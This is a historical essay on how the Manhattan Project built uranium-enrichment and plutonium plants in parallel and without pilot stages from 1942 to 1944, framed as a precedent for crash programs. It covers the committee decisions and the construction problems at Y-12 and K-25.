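# Parallel plant construction in the Manhattan Project as a precedent for crash programs

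## What the Manhattan Project had to produce and why nobody knew how

In the Manhattan Project, the United States, with British and Canadian help, made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and spent most of its money on factories rather than on the bombs themselves. Between 1942 and 1945 it built three kinds of uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a group of plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Construction of these plants overlapped and began before anyone had run any of the processes on an industrial scale. That makes the project an obvious precedent for estimating how fast a completely new kind of plant can be built when time matters more than money, and how fast it might be built if AI systems did the designing and supervising.

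### The two materials

Certain heavy atoms split when a neutron strikes them, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further atoms. A bomb needs this chain reaction to grow enormously before the material blows itself apart. Natural uranium will not work because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. The useful isotope (isotopes are variants of one element whose nuclei differ in weight) is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent, about one atom in 140. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling 2010), John Dunning's group at Columbia University and Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota had proved by March 1940 that uranium-235 was the isotope that fissioned with slow neutrons.

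Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7 percent. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same chemistry, so no acid or solvent will separate them. Their weights differ by three parts in 238, and every workable method has to exploit the slight difference this makes to how the atoms move. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's first public account of the project, calculated how much separation was needed. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 140 of uranium-238, and uranium that is 90 percent uranium-235 has nine for every one, so a plant has to multiply the ratio by about 1,260.

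The other candidate was plutonium, an element that does not occur in nature in usable amounts. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at Berkeley, identified the new element in February 1941 and by May had found it 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission. Plutonium was attractive because it is a different element from uranium, so chemists could separate the two by ordinary chemical means. But making it required vast numbers of neutrons. A cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, could produce specks of plutonium. Producing kilograms required a reactor (then called a "pile"), in which a chain reaction sustains itself in a large mass of ordinary uranium. No reactor existed at the start of 1942. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago got the first one to run on December 2 of that year.

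Nobody knew how much uranium-235 or plutonium a bomb would take, either. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that it would take somewhere between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which left the size of the factory uncertain by a factor of fifty. The committee's first report, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, had given three to five years that May as an optimistic estimate for separating enough uranium, and allowed some years of development for plutonium. It concluded that bombs could hardly be ready before 1945, which turned out to be about right.

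### Three ways to enrich uranium

Electromagnetic separation gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve and can be caught in a separate cup. One pass separates the isotopes almost completely, but collecting much material was difficult because charged atoms are hard to make in bulk and a dense beam of them spoils its own focus. Gosling cites an estimate that a single instrument of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The Uranium Committee, which then advised the government, had ruled the method out for large-scale work. When Smyth, a Princeton physicist who took part in its meetings, brought it up again, he heard that others had looked into it and thought it impossible. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, disagreed. On December 6, 1941, he reported that his Berkeley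 laboratory could collect a microgram of uranium-235, with most of the uranium-238 removed, in an hour. At that rate a gram would take 114 years, but this was more than two hundred times faster than the older estimate, and Lawrence's team had done it with a converted research machine. Nobody knew whether beams strong enough for a factory would stay in focus.

Gaseous diffusion works because lighter molecules in a gas move slightly faster on average. If a plant pumps a gaseous uranium compound against a porous barrier, slightly more of the light molecules than of the heavy ones get through. By Smyth's calculation, one pass multiplies the ratio of light to heavy molecules by at most 1.0043, against the 1,260 required, so the gas has to pass through a long chain of stages, called a cascade. By the end of 1941 experimenters had made a single stage work in the laboratory, with about the gain that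 theory predicted. They estimated from this that one type of plant would need some 5,000 stages and many acres of barrier to produce a kilogram a day. They did not have the barrier, which had to contain millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch and survive uranium hexafluoride, the only suitable gas and a corrosive one. Gosling notes that the Columbia group had still not produced any uranium-235 by November 1942.

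The centrifuge works like a cream separator. A cylinder full of the same gas spins very fast, the heavier molecules crowd toward the wall, and the operator draws off the lighter ones near the middle. Many scientists at first thought this was the best hope, and it received much of the early money. In theory it has an advantage for a heavy element like uranium, because the separation depends on the difference between the two masses, whereas diffusion depends on the square root of their ratio, which is very close to one. Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia had separated the isotopes this way. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, his machine could run only briefly before it broke down, and an estimate at the end of 1941 put the number of centrifuges needed to produce a kilogram a day at 22,000. The centrifuge later became the most efficient method, according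 to the museum's biography, *Jesse Beams*. The wartime doubts were about what engineers could get working in two or three years, and those doubts still look reasonable.

### Two ways to build a reactor

Splitting atoms release fast neutrons, but a reactor that burns natural uranium needs slow ones, because they split uranium-235 readily. Uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons as they slow down, so the reactor holds its uranium in lumps inside a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Whether the reaction continues depends on the multiplication factor *k*, which is the number of new neutrons each generation produces divided by the number it started with. If 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, *k* is 1.05 and the reaction grows, but if they lead to 99, it dies out.

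Graphite was the moderator that American researchers could buy. At Columbia, Fermi and his colleagues built test stacks of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a reaction but large enough to let them calculate *k* for an infinitely large stack. In the fall of 1941 Fermi reported a value of about 0.87. At that value, 100 neutrons become 87 in the next generation, then 76, then 66, and the reaction dies out however large the pile is. Everyone involved agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise *k*, but nobody could promise that it would pass 1. The commercial graphite on hand contained an impurity that absorbed neutrons, and the little uranium metal available was of poor quality.

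Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, is the better moderator. It absorbs almost no neutrons, and British physicists believed it would give a chain reaction in a fairly small pile. But hardly any of it existed. The British held 165 liters, which they had smuggled out of France, while a plutonium plant would have needed extremely large quantities, so choosing heavy water meant building another new industry first. By early 1942 neither kind of reactor had run, so nobody had recovered plutonium from reactor fuel. Seaborg's team obtained its first pure sample of plutonium, a microscopic one, only that August.

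These gaps differed in kind from the ones in enrichment. Smyth argued that the open questions for the enrichment methods were cost, efficiency and time, so the problem was "fundamentally technical, not scientific". Plutonium reached that stage only after the first pile had run and chemists had separated the first micrograms. The distinction is fair, but the people looking for a diffusion barrier had a purely technical problem and still had no idea how to solve it.

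### The method the Navy kept

Thermal diffusion, another route to uranium-235, was outside the main project. It puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot wall and a cold one. The lighter isotope tends to gather near the hot wall, where the liquid rises, and so collects at the top. The physicist Philip Abelson proposed the method in September 1940 and worked on it first at the National Bureau of Standards and then at the Naval Research Laboratory. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Navy paid for the work because it wanted nuclear-powered submarines.

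The main project's indifference to liquid thermal diffusion is a little odd given the laboratory evidence. In January 1942 a single Abelson column achieved a separation at least as good as anything gaseous diffusion or the centrifuge had shown in preliminary tests. But the Uranium Committee had considered and dropped the idea in 1940, and the British report that persuaded Washington to take the bomb seriously in 1941 also dismissed it. Theory was no help either, as Smyth called the theory of thermal diffusion in liquids "practically impossible". Bush and Conant, the project's civilian heads, received reports on Abelson's work in the summer of 1942. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that it would take too long to make a major contribution, especially as the electromagnetic and reactor work was going well. They returned to it two years later.

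### Who ran what

Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution in Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt in 1940 to give scientists their own body within the government. From June 1941 he directed its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reported directly to the President. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was effectively his deputy on uranium matters and chaired the S-1 Executive Committee, the small group that supervised the research from June 1942. Three scientists on that committee ran the competing programs. Lawrence directed electromagnetic separation at Berkeley, Harold Urey directed diffusion and heavy water at Columbia, and Compton directed the reactor work at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. This was a sensible way to get expert advice, but it had the obvious drawback that each of the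 three was judging a competition that included his own program.

The Army joined the project to build the plants. In August 1942 its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District under Colonel James Marshall, who delayed buying the Tennessee site. On September 17 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort, and within two days he had moved to acquire the site. From then on Groves made the decisions, with advice from the scientists and oversight from a small Military Policy Committee chaired by Bush.

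J. Robert Oppenheimer is less important to the history of the plants than his fame suggests. He was a theoretical physicist at Berkeley who in 1942 led a study of how much material a bomb would need, and from 1943 he directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, describes him as scientific director of the whole Manhattan Project, as many people do, but he did not run Oak Ridge or Hanford.

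Private firms did most of the engineering. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, M. W. Kellogg, which designed chemical plants, studied gaseous diffusion from 1942. Westinghouse tried to make Beams's centrifuges durable. DuPont, a large chemical company, took on the plutonium plants and shared responsibility for producing plutonium with Compton's laboratory. These were some of the most capable industrial companies in the world, but none had ever made what Groves wanted.

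### Five terms

A *crash program* is a project that accepts much higher cost and waste to finish sooner. The Manhattan Project followed the rule that, in Smyth's words, "cost in time was more important than cost in money". According to *Los Alamos*, a history of the weapons laboratory's early years, isotope separation was so expensive that a for-profit business would have had to shut down. The project continued and had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

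There are two different ways to save time on a project, and people often confuse them. *Parallel paths* means trying two or more different methods for the same task at the same time. *Concurrency* means starting design, construction and operation before the research they depend on is finished. Suppose a man who has never baked needs a birthday cake by six. If he puts a sponge in the oven and a cheesecake in the refrigerator, planning to serve whichever comes out well, he is using parallel paths. This protects him if one method fails, but he may make a cake nobody needs. If he makes only the sponge, but starts mixing while a friend is still testing the recipe and phoning in corrections, he is using concurrency. This saves the hours he would have spent waiting for the recipe, but he may have to throw away batter when the friend calls, and he has no other cake if the sponge fails.

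The Manhattan Project began building several plants while researchers were still testing the processes those plants would use. Gosling describes engineers freezing plant designs based on unfinished research into three unproven processes, knowing that later findings would force changes.

The step that concurrency most often squeezes out is the *pilot plant*, a small working plant that tests a process before the full-scale one goes up. The centrifuge got one, in New Jersey, and it separated the isotopes about as well as theory had predicted. Gosling writes that the project eliminated this stage entirely, which is too strong, because there was also a pilot reactor and chemical plant at Oak Ridge. The project broke ground on that pilot, however, only six months before the huge complex at Hanford that it was supposed to inform, by the dates in the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan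 Project?*

The *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's shortest possible duration. The term came after the Manhattan Project, but the idea applies to any project. For a cake, the chain is mixing, baking, cooling and icing. Having a second cook make the icing while the cake bakes does not finish the cake any sooner, but a hotter oven might. For the bomb, the chain ran largely through the plants. Oak Ridge and Hanford did not deliver enough enriched uranium and plutonium for the first weapons until the middle of 1945, and the first test followed on July 16.

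## The 1942 decision to build several plants at once

In December 1941 Bush wanted to build pilot plants first and bring in the Army when full-scale construction started. According to Smyth, he thought the pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. An early planning report, now in the National Security Archive at George Washington University, also called for engineers to build and test trial centrifuges and diffusion units before anyone spent large sums. Twelve months later Roosevelt had approved about a hundred times Bush's figure for full-scale plants using three different processes, and most of the pilot plants had been dropped from the schedule. This took two separate decisions, to build several kinds of plant at the same time and to build them without small-scale trials.

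### Conant's slower horse

Lawrence's results at Berkeley raised hopes early in 1942. On March 9 Bush told Roosevelt that electromagnetic separation might be a short cut and that a bomb was possible in 1944 if the project hurried. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence", as Gosling relates. Trying the best method first and moving on to the next only if it failed would have been cheaper, but that approach was now hard to defend.

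It was also unclear which method was best. The candidates were gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, a graphite pile and a heavy-water pile. In a letter quoted in Lenfle (2011), *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Conant told Bush that all five looked equally promising and would enter expensive pilot-plant development within six months. (Lenfle mistakenly describes all five as ways of separating uranium.) But their times to production might differ by six months or a year because of unforeseeable delays. If Bush dropped one, two or three of them now, he might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Conant's concern was lost time, since he assumed that most of the methods would eventually work and that luck would decide which one did so first.

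Lenfle took the letter from Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), an early study of parallel development. He dates it May 14 in one place and April 14 in another. May 14 is almost certainly right. In May, Bush told Conant to gather the program chiefs and recommend what to do about every route, and they met on May 23. A letter about whether to drop some of the routes makes much more sense nine days before that meeting than five weeks before it.

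At the meeting the chiefs predicted six bombs by July 1944, and possibly by January. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* reports that Conant saw two unattractive choices. He could back a "Napoleonic" program on all fronts for hundreds of millions of dollars, or he could bet on one method and perhaps end up with no bomb. The group recommended pushing everything to the pilot stage and into full production planning. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) reports that each of the five methods was estimated at the time to cost about $100 million.

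Conant wanted to build several plants at once mainly because of Germany. He reasoned that if several methods were likely to work, the Germans would probably find one too, and they might be as much as a year ahead. British intelligence had reported that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water. "Three months' delay might be fatal," Conant wrote. He also admitted to a less noble reason, that scientists whose method lost out might complain publicly.

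The committee recommended an all-out program only if the urgency justified one. In *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965), Conant stressed that only the President could have decided whether it did, because only he could weigh the bomb against everything else the war needed. Conant did not know whether Roosevelt had done so. He also said that the recommendation had been the group's and not his, but he remembered nothing of the meeting, so the letter is better evidence of what he thought.

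Bush copied Conant's views into his June report to Roosevelt after clearing them with Vice President Wallace, Secretary of War Stimson and General Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Roosevelt approved the report on June 17. According to Hershberg, Roosevelt's one key question was "Do you have the money?" Bush said he did, but the budget proposed for 1943 was only about $84 million, of which $54 million went to the Army for engineering, materials and sites, and the rest to the scientists for research and pilot plants. Roosevelt had accepted the principle of building all the plants but had not yet funded their construction.

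### Groves and the factor of ten

The project then lost most of the summer because the Army was slow to take over and the project could not get a high enough priority rating, which determined whose orders for scarce wartime materials suppliers filled first. Groves, who took command in September, got a better rating within days and announced that he would choose among the processes before the end of the year.

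On October 5 Groves met the scientists in Chicago and asked how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb. He expected an answer like 25 or 50 percent. They told him it was right within a factor of ten. In his memoir, which Lenfle quotes, Groves explained that if they estimated a hundred pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anywhere from ten pounds to a thousand. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

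An engineer normally sizes a plant by multiplying the material per bomb by the number of bombs wanted and dividing by the time available. If a plant is sized to make one bomb a month on the central estimate, but a bomb needs ten times as much material, the plant will make one every ten months, which in 1942 meant being too late for the war. If a bomb needs a tenth as much, the plant will make one every three days, and most of its capacity will be unnecessary. An engineer can cover an error of 25 percent by building a quarter more capacity, but covering a tenfold error would take ten plants, nine of them surplus if the original estimate proved correct.

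Planners could not wait for a better estimate of how much material a bomb needed, because scientists had to measure how enriched uranium and plutonium behaved and had only specks of either. Larger amounts would have to come from the plants, or at least from advanced prototypes. Theorists could not settle the question by calculation either. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley had concluded that a bomb needed about twice as much material as people had thought six months earlier.

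Groves could not settle the size of the plants, so he concentrated on starting them. His rule that October was that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both, because plants took time to build and time mattered more than money. He went further than Conant, who in May had wanted to keep pursuing every method until one was clearly worse than the others. Groves was prepared to pay for complete factories without knowing whether one method was worse.

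### Dropping the centrifuge

Even so, the project dropped one method, the centrifuge. Westinghouse could not get its model centrifuge to run reliably because parts kept failing from vibration. On October 26 Conant told Bush that the centrifuge was likely to be dropped, calling it the "weakest horse". On November 12 the Military Policy Committee accepted Conant and Groves's recommendation to stop planning a centrifuge plant, and the S-1 Executive Committee agreed two days later. In May, according to Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, a centrifuge plant had accounted for $38 million of an $80 million program and was supposed to start up by January 1944.

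Gosling writes that the committee cancelled the centrifuge project, but the Department of Energy history of the process describes continued, limited support for research. Engineers ran two machines at the pilot plant in 1943, while the enrichment methods that the committee had accepted went ahead without one. The centrifuge's backers kept trying to revive the project, and one proposal in February 1943 would have used centrifuges to finish enriching uranium from the diffusion plant. Groves ended the effort in January 1944.

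Dropping the centrifuge was reasonable on the evidence of 1942. Conant's test was whether a method had become clearly inferior, and the centrifuge, which vibrated until it broke, met that test better than any other method under consideration.

### The Lewis review

The ranking of the remaining methods was much less certain. In September the S-1 Executive Committee had considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but Conant talked the members out of it. On November 14 it ranked the pile and the electromagnetic plant ahead of gaseous diffusion, because the Columbia group still had no usable barrier, and ranked a second pile last.

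Doubts then arose about the pile. Conant received conflicting estimates of how much impurity plutonium could contain before it became useless in a weapon, along with a pessimistic calculation from a British scientist. Compton wrote to Conant that now was the time for faith. "It isn't faith we need now, Arthur," Conant replied. "It's works." DuPont, which Groves was trying to recruit to build the plutonium plants, thought mass production by 1945 was possible under the best circumstances but unlikely.

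On November 18 Groves asked Warren Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead one last review with three DuPont representatives. They spent two weeks traveling to Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley, then ranked the methods in a different order, with gaseous diffusion first. They supported the pile but wanted it to go through a pilot stage. They doubted that Lawrence could ever make enough uranium-235 to matter militarily, despite what Gosling calls an impassioned presentation, and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant to supply samples.

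This was the most independent review the project had that year, since its members did not run any of the competing laboratories. It was not fully independent, because three of the four came from DuPont, the company Groves wanted for the plutonium work. To their credit, they did not put plutonium first. One of them, Crawford Greenewalt, was in the room on December 2 when Fermi's pile started up. Groves had already told DuPont the day before to begin design and construction.

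Conant objected to the verdict on the electromagnetic method. He thought uranium a better prospect for a weapon than plutonium, and he pointed out that a diffusion plant would deliver no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running, while the electromagnetic method might, if all went well, yield enough for a bomb in 1944. On December 10 he and the Lewis group agreed on a compromise plant.

### What Roosevelt approved

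Bush sent his report to Roosevelt on December 16, 1942, and Roosevelt approved it on December 28. It covered a full-scale gaseous-diffusion plant, full-scale plutonium plants, the compromise electromagnetic plant and facilities for making heavy water. The report itemized about $500 million in costs. In November 1941, Compton's committee had guessed that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. The estimate had therefore risen at least fivefold in thirteen months, although it now included plutonium. By the end of the war the project had spent more than four times Bush's figure, including research and the towns for the workers.

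Bush was less optimistic than the program chiefs had been in May. He thought bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 and unlikely before then. His estimate was close to correct, and it was a year later than the date that had helped win support for the program in June.

### Skipping the pilot stage

The project gave up the pilot-plant stage gradually. The plan in December 1941 was for the Army to begin large-scale building once pilot plants were ready. In May 1942 the committee wanted pilot plants and production planning to proceed together. In September it recommended building an electromagnetic pilot plant in Tennessee and a large section of the full-scale plant at the same time. In November the Military Policy Committee decided to go directly to full-scale plants for diffusion, the pile and the electromagnetic method. Lewis's group tried to restore the pilot stage for the pile, but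 the S-1 Executive Committee overruled it on December 9.

A pilot plant helps a manager choose between processes and exposes faults while they are still cheap to fix. Once Groves had decided to build all three processes, he had much less use for a pilot plant as a way of choosing. Finding faults still mattered, but the value of finding them early depended on how long repairs would take. If a pilot plant takes a year and would reveal a fault that takes four months to fix in the finished factory, skipping the pilot saves eight months but wastes a lot of money. This calculation only works for faults that can be fixed. If no one could make a working barrier, a diffusion plant built without a pilot would be useless.

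Some small-scale work continued. The plutonium pilot plant at Oak Ridge went ahead, but it overlapped with the design of Hanford, so it could correct that design but not delay it. Lawrence's staff had been refining their separation tanks in a large research magnet at Berkeley. Diffusion had the least small-scale work to draw on, though Lewis had just ranked it first. Gosling blames the missing pilot stage for intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting during the production plants' trial runs.

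### Did the reasoning hold up?

Conant's premise that the methods were equally promising was generous even in May 1942. Diffusion had already slipped in priority because of the barrier, and the centrifuge method needed tens of thousands of machines. But the rankings soon changed. Scherer notes that the favorites in December 1941 were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. By September 1942 the electromagnetic method was in front, and by December diffusion was back on top and the centrifuge had been dropped. Choosing a single method at any of these points would have meant relying on evidence that was outdated within months.

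A rough calculation shows how much time parallel construction could save under Conant's argument. Suppose every route eventually works, and each is independently delayed by zero to twelve months, with all lengths equally likely. With *n* routes, the first to finish has an expected delay of 12/(*n* + 1) months. The last column uses the 1942 figure of $100 million per route.

| Routes | Expected delay (months) | Months saved by the last route added | Cost per month saved |
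|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | $50 million |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | $100 million |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | $167 million |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | $250 million |

If a three-month delay could be fatal, as Conant believed, then three routes were worth pursuing and the fifth was unnecessary. The extra routes become more valuable after allowing for the chance that a route fails completely, which was a real possibility in 1942. But the calculation also assumes that the routes were independent, and only some of them were.

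Pursuing both uranium and plutonium was the best hedge. Lenfle quotes historians of Los Alamos who call the two materials' uncertainties complementary, because uranium-235 was fairly well understood but very hard to separate, while plutonium was easy to separate but almost unknown. A failed diffusion barrier would not have affected the reactors, and the November scare over impurities did not affect uranium. Electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion were also a good hedge. The first depended on keeping strong beams in focus and the second on a membrane, so there was little reason for both to fail together.

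Diffusion and the centrifuge had more in common, since both used uranium hexafluoride and needed huge numbers of parts finished to tolerances that American industry had never had to meet. Dropping the centrifuge therefore reduced the project's protection against failure by less than losing a fully independent method would have. A heavy-water pile was a backup in case graphite failed as a moderator, but it would have made the same plutonium, with the same chemistry and the same doubts about whether it would work in a bomb. In 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest bomb design, a problem that a second type of reactor would not have solved.

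No combination of plants protected the project if a bomb needed ten times more material than expected, because every plant would then be too small. Two uranium plants could combine their output, but that would only double the material. Uranium ore was another shared risk, though a minor one, since the project had 1,200 tons of high-grade ore on Staten Island and expected to need 150 tons through mid-1944.

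The routes also competed for steel, engineers and priority ratings, so adding one could slow the rest. The table does not include this effect, and Roosevelt apparently did not consider it when he asked Bush about the money. Army officers were incredulous at the resources that developing every method would take, and Conant said in 1965 that priority was what "the thing really all turned on".

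## Building the electromagnetic and gaseous-diffusion plants, 1943 to 1944

On January 14, 1943, Groves told the companies that would build the electromagnetic plant that he wanted its first unit running by July 1. Gosling writes that the demand stunned them. Lawrence's laboratory was still supplying experimental data the designers needed, and when digging began in Tennessee five weeks later, only the foundation drawings had been approved. The gaseous-diffusion plant, started a few months later, had a more basic problem because nobody yet knew how to make the barrier that would separate the uranium isotopes.

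Stone & Webster, a large engineering firm, designed and built the electromagnetic plant, code-named Y-12. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, agreed to run it. Westinghouse, General Electric, Allis-Chalmers and Chapman Valve made most of the equipment.

### The racetracks

Lawrence's separator was a vacuum tank in a strong magnetic field. Each tank collected very little uranium-235, so the plant needed hundreds of them. Engineers arranged 96 tanks between magnet coils in a closed oval called a racetrack. Each racetrack was in effect a small plant that could run independently of the others.

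Y-12 enriched uranium in two stages because beams strong enough for production blurred, and one pass left uranium that was still mostly uranium-238. Alpha racetracks processed natural uranium, and smaller Beta racetracks enriched the Alpha product further. The first plan called for five Alpha tracks in three buildings and two Beta tracks in a fourth, all to be finished by the end of 1943.

The fullest account of the construction is the Army's own. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, Groves commissioned a classified history of the project in late 1944, and it ran to thirty-six volumes. The Manhattan District (1947) compiled the volume on building Y-12, which has a proud tone but records many things that went wrong.

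Stone & Webster started digging on February 18. Soon the draftsmen could not produce blueprints as fast as the builders needed them, and work on the Beta building began before formal authorization. These details come from Atomic Archive's *Construction of Y-12*, which reproduces Gosling's text.

The third Alpha building shows the problems that overlapping the work could cause. Test borings had suggested solid ground, but excavators found limestone too shattered and eroded to support the building. On an ordinary job the engineers might have moved it, but by then it was May, the other buildings were well along, and the plant's layout depended on where each one stood, so they kept the site. Power shovels stripped the ground, and workers dug clay and broken rock out of the crevices by hand and washed the crevices out with fire hoses. Builders then poured a concrete mat over much of the area to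 lock the boulders together.

Workers were as hard to keep as to find. Stone & Webster's recruiters interviewed about 400,000 people over the life of the program. In the summer of 1943, workers quit at least as fast as new ones arrived, mainly because they had nowhere decent to live. Many shared cars from distant towns, so when one driver failed to turn up, four or five others missed work too.

### Silver from the Treasury

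The magnets needed an enormous amount of copper, which the arms industry also wanted. Silver conducts electricity at least as well, and the Treasury had a lot of it in a vault at West Point, New York. Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) reports that Secretary of War Stimson asked to borrow some from Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau.

Published figures for the silver loan differ mostly in rounding. Myers, in *Manhattan Project*, an article for coin collectors, gives 14,700 tons, while Inside Science and Atomic Archive both give almost 15,000. Reed, in *Bullion to B-fields*, a paper that draws on the Army's documents, gives over 14,000. These are American tons of 2,000 pounds, so 14,700 tons is about 13,300 metric tons, or roughly 430 million troy ounces, the usual unit for silver. Contractors melted the bars and made them into magnet coils and busbars, the heavy conductors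 that carried current around the top of each racetrack.

This was a good bargain for the government because the silver did not wear out, and the Treasury gave up only the use of metal that had been sitting in a vault. Myers dates its return to June 1, 1970. By Reed's dates, the melting began in October 1942, two months before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants and four months before excavation began for Y-12. If the Army had waited for an approved plant before looking for a conductor, the coils would have been late as well.

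The silver solved only one shortage. Electronic tubes, generators and regulators were still hard to get, and Atomic Archive calls the lack of them the most serious threat to Groves's deadline. Last-minute design changes kept disrupting the manufacturers. Equipment also arrived in the wrong order, so the Army built warehouses between the town and the plant to store parts until crews had everything they needed for the next step. Lawrence toured the site in May 1943 and was impressed by its scale. He then returned to Berkeley to continue what he called the "awful job" of finishing the racetracks on time.

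### A test unit, rather late

Stone & Webster built something like a pilot plant at Y-12, but too late to influence the main design much. It was a separate building with two small experimental tracks, one for each stage of the process. Crews put up its superstructure in 21 days. In the part that would handle Beta material, they lined the lower walls with glazed tile and took care to leave no cracks or joints in the floor, because a spill could waste enriched uranium that had taken weeks to collect.

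Workers finished the Alpha test unit on August 5, 1943, but could not run it because rust and scale had fouled the water system that cooled the electrical controls. The Army brought in a consulting firm, which recommended a change in the piping, and by August 19 Tennessee Eastman had the unit. Stone & Webster then made the same change in every later installation. The fault delayed the test unit by about two weeks, but it could have stopped the whole plant. If the unit had been ready six months earlier, it would probably have exposed several other faults.

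During the summer and fall of 1943, Tennessee Eastman hired and trained almost 5,000 people to operate and maintain the Y-12 electromagnetic plant. Each control-room operator looked after two panels, one for each of two tanks. According to captions published by the Department of Energy, Y-12 needed almost 22,000 workers by the spring of 1945, so the initial hires made up less than a quarter of the workforce it eventually required.

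### The first track fails

The first Alpha track was ready for trial runs on November 1, 1943, four months after the date Groves had set. Problems started at once, as the magnets dragged the huge vacuum tanks as much as three inches out of position, straining the connected pipes. Once crews understood the cause, they solved this fairly easily by securing the tanks in place. But tanks also leaked, welds failed, circuits malfunctioned and the new operators made frequent mistakes, according to Atomic Archive's *Shakedown at Y-12*.

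The worst trouble was in the magnet coils, which were cooled by circulating oil. Early tests showed that the insulation was inadequate, and by December 4 several coils had failed. A committee of experts blamed short circuits caused by moisture in the oil and insulation and by scale and other dirt in the oil lines. Groves arrived on December 15 and shut the track down.

The committee wanted every coil returned to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, for cleaning and rewinding. Crews also had to clean all the oil piping in the building, and the engineers wrote much stricter cleaning rules for the tracks still to come. Four months earlier, there had been rust in the test unit's water pipes. The August repair would not have fixed the coils, because the dirt that affected them was in the oil pipes, but the rust might have prompted someone to check the other pipes.

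The second track was nearly ready when the first one failed. Before applying full power, crews dried its coils with circulating heated oil and raised the current gradually. The track started in mid-January 1944 and was the first to do useful work. The Army's account describes the drying as a success. Atomic Archive calls the track a maintenance nightmare, with electrical failures and defective parts accumulating faster than anyone could repair them. Both accounts can be right, since drying the coils prevented only one kind of failure, not those caused by bad tubes or leaking tanks.

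While the first track's coils were being rewound, crews rebuilt the track with coils that Allis-Chalmers had made for the fifth track, in another building. They could do this because the tracks had the same design. Taking these coils delayed the fifth track but brought the first back sooner than waiting for the rewound coils would have.

### Output against the plan

By the end of February 1944 the second track had produced about 200 grams of uranium containing 12 percent uranium-235, enough to send samples to Los Alamos and feed the first Beta unit.

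The second Alpha track's first 200 grams of product contained 24 grams of uranium-235 and took about six weeks to make, an average of a little over half a gram of uranium-235 a day. In May 1942, Lawrence had forecast that an electromagnetic plant could make 100 grams a day and deliver its first product within a year. Five Alpha tracks running at the second track's rate would have made less than 3 grams a day, even if the Beta stage lost nothing. At that rate, making 2 kilograms, the bottom of the 1941 range for one bomb, would have taken two years. This comparison is harsh because the first six weeks of a new machine are usually its worst, but nothing in those weeks suggested that running slightly more smoothly would bring the plant to its target.

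The Beta building opened on March 11, but its beams were so poorly focused that Lawrence's engineers had to redesign the equipment completely. Beam focus was an old concern with the electromagnetic method, and Lawrence's team now had to resolve it with scarce Alpha product in a plant already behind schedule.

### A plant without its main part

In December 1942 the Army hired M. W. Kellogg to design and build the gaseous-diffusion plant, code-named K-25. Unusually, the contract did not require the company to guarantee that it could do so. Kellogg set up a separate firm for the job, Kellex, and put its own vice president of engineering, Percival Keith, in charge.

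K-25 needed thousands of nearly identical stages, each with a pump, a large tank and a barrier inside the tank. The uranium gas was so corrosive that the tanks had to be lined with nickel. Solid nickel tanks would have exhausted the national supply, so Chrysler worked out how to plate steel ones, which took about a thousandth as much nickel. It converted a whole Detroit factory to make them. Several companies refused to make the pumps or gave up on them. Allis-Chalmers agreed to build a new pump factory before the design was settled, and an engineer at another company then came up with a seal that worked.

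Groves and Keith could solve these hard problems by finding a capable company and giving it money, nickel and priority. The barrier was a different kind of problem because it needed uniformly fine holes over acres of material and could not clog or corrode. Small samples sometimes came close, but nobody could make them reliably, let alone in bulk.

Kellex and the Army went ahead with everything else. According to the K-25 volume of the Manhattan District's history (1947), work on the power plant site began at the end of May 1943. The power plant came first because the pumps needed electricity at several frequencies, and Kellex wanted at least one of the special generators running by March 1, 1944. Crews poured the first concrete for the process buildings on October 21, 1943, and began putting up the steel on January 19, 1944. The completed building was almost half a mile long.

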